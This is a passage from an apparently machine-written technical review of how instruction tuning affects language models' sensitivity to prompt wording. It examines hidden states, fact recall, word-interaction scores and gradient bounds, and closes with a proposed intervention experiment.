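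Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, found a related pattern in Qwen-plus's answers to 12,000 instructions, each in 11 versions. Scores varied less across versions for instructions where the model did well on average. This is weak support, because a ceiling effect could produce the same pattern, and some versions added irrelevant background or deliberate vagueness.

Finally, the number of wordings affects the result. The October check used one paraphrase per prompt and averaged the results. Thakur and colleagues also report accuracy when a model gets credit only for problems it solves in every wording, which lowered Phi-4's GSM8K score from 93.4% to 38.2%. Like item-level agreement, this score drops as researchers add wordings. With 20 rewordings, a failure risk of about 4% per wording would account for most of that drop if failures were independent, though the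 risk must be higher if they cluster on certain problems. Someone who asks a question once faces the risk from only one wording.

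## What happens inside the model when the wording changes

A tuned model that gives the same answer to two wordings may no longer be sensitive to the difference, or it may still be sensitive but favor that answer too strongly for the wording to change it. Researchers can check this in open models by reading and altering the numbers the model computes while producing its answer.

A language model processes a prompt in a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. The last token's final hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token.

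Some differences between hidden states don't affect the answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on a counting task with five wordings of the instruction. The correct answer was 10. Just before a late layer, the hidden state pointed to 10 under two of the wordings, but the model answered 14 to one and 10 to the other. Under another wording, the hidden state pointed to 8, and the model still answered 10. This is one task in one small model, but it shows that knowing whether two hidden states match is not enough to predict whether the answers will match.

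### Distances between paraphrases

Fierro and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning brings paraphrases closer together inside a model. They compared final hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In some models, all sentences have similar hidden states, so they subtracted the average similarity of sentences with different meanings from that of paraphrases. A larger difference means the model better separates changes of wording from changes of meaning.

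| Sentences | LLaMA-7B | Ten tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar sentences, only some with the same meaning | 0.010 | 0.014 to 0.045 |
| Sets of paraphrases from a sentence database | 0.140 | 0.108 to 0.308 |
| Unfinished factual statements | 0.474 | 0.513 to 0.629 |

The gap was larger in the tuned models than in the base model in 28 of the 30 comparisons. It was also larger in the tuned versions of T5 and Falcon. The prompts may explain part of the difference. For the first two sets of sentences, two of the three prompts for the tuned models asked for the sentence's meaning or a summary, compared with one of the three for LLaMA. Asking about meaning could itself bring paraphrases closer together.

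A larger gap also did not reliably make answers more consistent. Across the ten tuned models, the gap on factual statements was almost uncorrelated with the consistency of factual answers (0.10). In Falcon, the gap grew after tuning while factual consistency fell.

### Three steps in recalling a fact

To find out why most of the tuned LLaMA models gave more consistent factual answers, Fierro and colleagues used an earlier account of how language models recall facts. Take the unfinished sentence "Marie Curie was born in". On this account, the model completes it in three steps:

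1. The hidden state of the subject, "Marie Curie", comes to encode related attributes, such as physics, Poland and Warsaw.
2. Information about the relation, "was born in", reaches the last token.
3. Later layers extract the attribute that fits the relation, "Warsaw", and pass it to the last token.

Tuning improved the first step, recalling the subject's attributes. The researchers identified the 50 vocabulary tokens that the subject's hidden state most resembled, then measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share was higher in all ten tuned models than in LLaMA, including those whose answers were no more consistent than LLaMA's, so better recall cannot fully explain the gains in consistency.

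They found no evidence that tuning improved the second step. Layers 3 to 8 seemed to carry most of the information about the relation, and in those layers LLaMA separated paraphrases from other sentences about as well as the tuned models did.

The third step, extraction, did not improve either. Fierro and colleagues counted how often the output of an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, already pointed to the model's final answer. LLaMA had one of the highest rates. Among the tuned models, those with lower rates tended to be less consistent, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.93 in seven layers. The researchers conclude that tuning makes factual answers more consistent by improving recall of the subject's attributes, provided it does not damage extraction.

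*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also suggests that tuning leaves the last step mostly unchanged. The late components that retrieve answers had almost the same effects in Llama 3.1 8B and its tuned version, but tuning strengthened the components that carry an opinion stated in the prompt.

The second step matters most for wording sensitivity because the paraphrases in this test reword the relation, for example from "was born in" to "is originally from", and leave the subject unchanged. If tuning had taught the models to treat such phrases alike, the improvement should have appeared in that step. The results look more like better access to facts, which makes the right answer easier to reach from any wording. Consistent with this, the more accurate of the ten tuned models also tended to be more consistent across wordings (correlation 0.75). But accuracy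 doesn't fully explain consistency, since some tuned models were more consistent than LLaMA without being more accurate.

### Interactions between words

Qin and colleagues measured how combinations of words contribute to an answer, then checked whether those contributions stayed the same when the template changed.

Their example is "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Neither word suggests a beginner by itself, so the meaning depends on both being present. To measure this, researchers hide words by replacing them with a placeholder token and record a score v, the log-odds of the correct answer. The interaction between the two words is

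I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

Suppose the log-odds of "beginner" are −1.0 with both words hidden, −0.8 with only "green" visible, −0.5 with only "hand" visible and 2.0 with both visible. Alone, "green" adds 0.2 and "hand" adds 0.5, so if the effects were additive, the log-odds with both visible would be −0.3. The actual value is 2.3 higher, and that difference is the interaction between the two words (2.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 2.3).

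For a set S of any size, the formula is

I_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) v(S′)

The sum runs over every subset S′ of S, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S′) is the score when only the words in S′ are visible. A ten-word question has 1,024 subsets, so the method takes a lot of computation. Qin and colleagues also calculate a second kind of interaction, which takes effect when any word in the set is present. They divide the score between the two kinds so that as few effects as possible are large.

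The interactions and the score with every word hidden add up exactly to the model's score. The same identity holds for any function of the words, so it doesn't guarantee that interactions describe the model's reasoning, although Qin and colleagues treat it as a guarantee. Better evidence is that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce the model's scores closely, including its scores on questions with hidden words.

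### Measuring how much the interactions change

In one example, the question was which animal does not lay eggs. When the template changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS", the model's answer changed from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell only slightly, from 0.624 to 0.608. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.518 to −0.059, so a combination that had supported the correct answer now counted slightly against it.

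To turn such changes into a score, the researchers first rescale the effects so that the largest has a size of 1. They keep every interaction that exceeds 0.1 under at least one of the two templates. If an interaction has effect a under one template and b under the other, its change is

|a − b| / [(|a| + |b|)/2]

The result is 0 if the effect stays the same, 0.67 if it doubles, and 2, the maximum, whenever it changes sign. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" scores 0.03, and the four-word interaction scores 2. A model's sensitivity is the average of these scores over interactions, pairs of templates, and questions.

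The 50 open models scored from 1.27 for the tuned Qwen2.5 72B to 1.75 for the base version of Mistral 7B. These are large changes, since a model would score 1.27 if every important effect shrank to 22% of its original size.

Such changes often occurred even when the answer stayed the same. In the cases of this kind that Qin and colleagues examined closely, 60% to 80% of the important interactions were unstable, meaning that they changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Across all questions for several models, most interactions were also unstable when the answer stayed the same, and only 3% to 7% were stable when it changed.

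Tuned models were usually less sensitive to wording. The next table shows this for 15 base models and their tuned versions, and how the result changes when the threshold of 0.1 is raised or lowered. It is calculated from the models' published scores on school science questions.

| Threshold | Average, base | Average, tuned | Pairs in which the tuned model scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.624 | 1.565 | 13 of 15 |
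| 0.10 | 1.646 | 1.559 | 14 of 15 |
| 0.20 | 1.663 | 1.547 | 15 of 15 |

Tuning lowered the average score by only about 5% at the paper's threshold. The threshold hardly affects the direction of the result, but it does affect the size. The reduction is twice as large at 0.20 as at 0.05, which suggests that tuning mainly stabilised the strongest interactions.

Interactions among up to a third of the words in the question were already the most stable, and most of the improvement came from them. Interactions among more than two thirds of the words were the least stable, and tuning barely changed them.

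Larger models and prompts with a solved example showed the same pattern. For most models, the first example helped more than the second or third. Tuning may stabilise the interactions in the same way as a solved example, by making the task clear from the start.

Qin and colleagues credit supervised fine-tuning for the difference between base and tuned models, but several of the tuned models also had RLHF.

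### How much the interaction scores can show

The main test used five templates that differed only in capital letters, colons and brackets. Tuned models also did best on these changes in other studies. Qin and colleagues repeated the analysis on open-ended requests with paraphrases and reordered instructions, mainly using Llama 2 models, and again found the tuned models less sensitive. This test is less direct because a paraphrase replaces some of the words whose interactions the method compares.

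The open-ended result conflicts with the POSIX scores of Chatterjee and colleagues, who found Llama 2's chat version far more sensitive than its base model to paraphrases of open-ended requests. The requests were different, but sharper answer distributions may explain part of the conflict, because they can raise POSIX scores while their effect on the interaction measure largely cancels out in its rescaling step. Sharper distributions alone are therefore unlikely to explain the lower interaction scores, which makes those scores some of the better evidence for a real reduction in sensitivity.

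If a template raises the log-odds of option B by the same amount for every question, it may change many answers, but the measure won't detect the shift because all the interactions between words stay the same. Because the measure is relative, it can also exaggerate small changes. An effect that moves from 0.11 to −0.01 gets the maximum score, just like one that moves from 1 to −1.

Interactions among many words may look unstable partly because they combine more scores. An interaction between two words combines four scores, while one among eight words combines 256. Suppose a new template shifts each score by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two-word interaction then typically shifts by about 0.1 × √4 = 0.2, and the eight-word interaction by about 0.1 × √256 = 1.6. Real shifts are partly shared between similar versions of a question, which would reduce the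 difference. But interactions among many words could still look unstable in a model that handles complicated questions well.

Most of the scores are also for questions with missing words, which users rarely ask, and the results may depend on the placeholder that replaces those words. The pair with the largest improvement, Qwen2 7B, is the only one for which the paper lists different placeholders for the base and tuned models. Without this pair, the average improvement at the 0.10 threshold falls from 0.087 to 0.078, so the overall result does not depend on it.

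Finally, hidden states show less benefit from tuning than interactions do. Qin and colleagues measured how similar a model's final hidden states were under different prompts. The states were more similar in the tuned model in seven of the 15 pairs and less similar in the other eight. They argue that hidden-state similarity is therefore a poor measure of sensitivity, partly because it fails to show the expected benefit of tuning. That reasoning assumes the benefit the comparison was supposed to test. The result does not contradict Fierro and colleagues, who measured the similarity of paraphrases relative to other sentences, because tuning could move all sentences apart and still leave paraphrases relatively closer.

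### How equivalent prompts lead to different outputs

Liu and Chu tried to explain mathematically why prompts with the same meaning give different outputs. They treat the rest of the network after a given layer as a smooth function of the hidden state h. If two prompts have hidden states h₀ and h₁ that are close together, the difference in the log-probability of a token y is approximately

log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

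Here g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the log-probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. The dot means that one multiplies each number's change by its rate and adds up the results. This sum cannot exceed the length of g times the distance between the two states:

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The two outputs must therefore be similar if the hidden states are close enough or the gradient is small enough. Liu and Chu measured the distance between hidden states and the size of the gradient in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank too slowly to compensate, so the upper limit on the difference between outputs rose. They conclude that language models move equivalent prompts apart, while an image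 classifier they trained for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers.

Of the kinds of rewording compared, typos in most cases moved the hidden states furthest, followed by errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then replacing one to three words with equivalents. Typos break familiar words into unusual tokens, which may be why they often do more damage than paraphrases.

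The difference in output can be small even when the limit is high. For example, if the gradient has length 0.1 and the hidden states are 70 apart, the limit is 7, but the approximate difference is zero if the change in the hidden state is at right angles to the gradient. The approximation is reliable only for small distances, and 70 may be too large.

The contrast with the image classifier is also weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length one, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The language model's distances reach 70, so its vectors were not scaled this way, and some of the growth may come from the vectors getting longer. Without the distances between unrelated prompts, it is hard to tell whether equivalent prompts spread apart relative to unrelated ones.

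For their most direct evidence, they ran the model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from an equivalent prompt, and let the model finish. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log-probability fell from 2.49 (a factor of 12 in probability) to 1.66 when they made the swap a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at halfway, and 0.73 (a factor of 2) at three quarters. This shows that differences between hidden states contribute to differences in output. The larger effect in later layers is less informative, because a later swap leaves fewer layers in which the outputs can diverge again.

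The study offers a possible account of how wording affects outputs. It does not compare base models with tuned ones or identify any of the 11 models as tuned, so it cannot show whether tuning shrinks the distance, the gradient or neither.

### Removed, hidden or both

The internal evidence is consistent with a small but real reduction in sensitivity to wording after instruction tuning. The reduction appears in interactions among only a few words, and sharpening alone is unlikely to explain it. Many interactions still change with the wording even when the answer stays the same. Base models show this variation too, so tuning did not create it, and nobody has shown how much of it could change an answer.

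Some evidence suggests that a model's answers can stay stable even when its hidden states are sensitive to wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained small classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the hidden states of ten models, most of them tuned. The classifiers did worse as typos, unusual word order or translation made the statements less like ordinary text. This happened even for questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had answered correctly in a standard test. But the model might have answered the altered versions incorrectly, so its answers may have become less reliable along with its hidden states.

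Intervening on a model's internal activity can give stronger evidence that differences in that activity affect its answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, studied attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. Some heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced outputs resembling words for the task itself, such as "opposite" when the prompt asked for an antonym. On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it. The heads were more active when the model answered correctly. Copying their average activity from successful prompts into failed ones, then amplifying it, corrected some of the failures, so the internal difference between prompts affected the answers in those cases.

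A similar experiment could test whether the instability that remains after tuning affects behaviour:

1. Choose questions that a base model and its tuned version each answer the same way under two templates. Record how strongly each model prefers its answer, and how unstable its interactions are.
2. Run the first template and replace the hidden state at a middle layer with the one from the second template. Then repeat the run with the difference between the two states doubled and tripled.
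3. As a control, change the hidden state by the same amount in a random direction.
4. Count how often the answer changes, and compare the two models on questions where their preferences are about equally strong for their level of sharpness.

If the internal differences are harmless, exaggerating them should change answers no more often than the random changes do, and questions with unstable interactions should be no easier to disrupt than the rest. If tuning only hid the sensitivity to wording, exaggerating the differences should change the tuned model's answers as often as the base model's. Fewer changes in the tuned model would suggest that tuning had removed the sensitivity.

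The experiment would need to test several layers and pairs of templates. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that such swaps show only that an internal state contributes to behaviour in a particular setup, and that the result can vary with the prompts and the measure.
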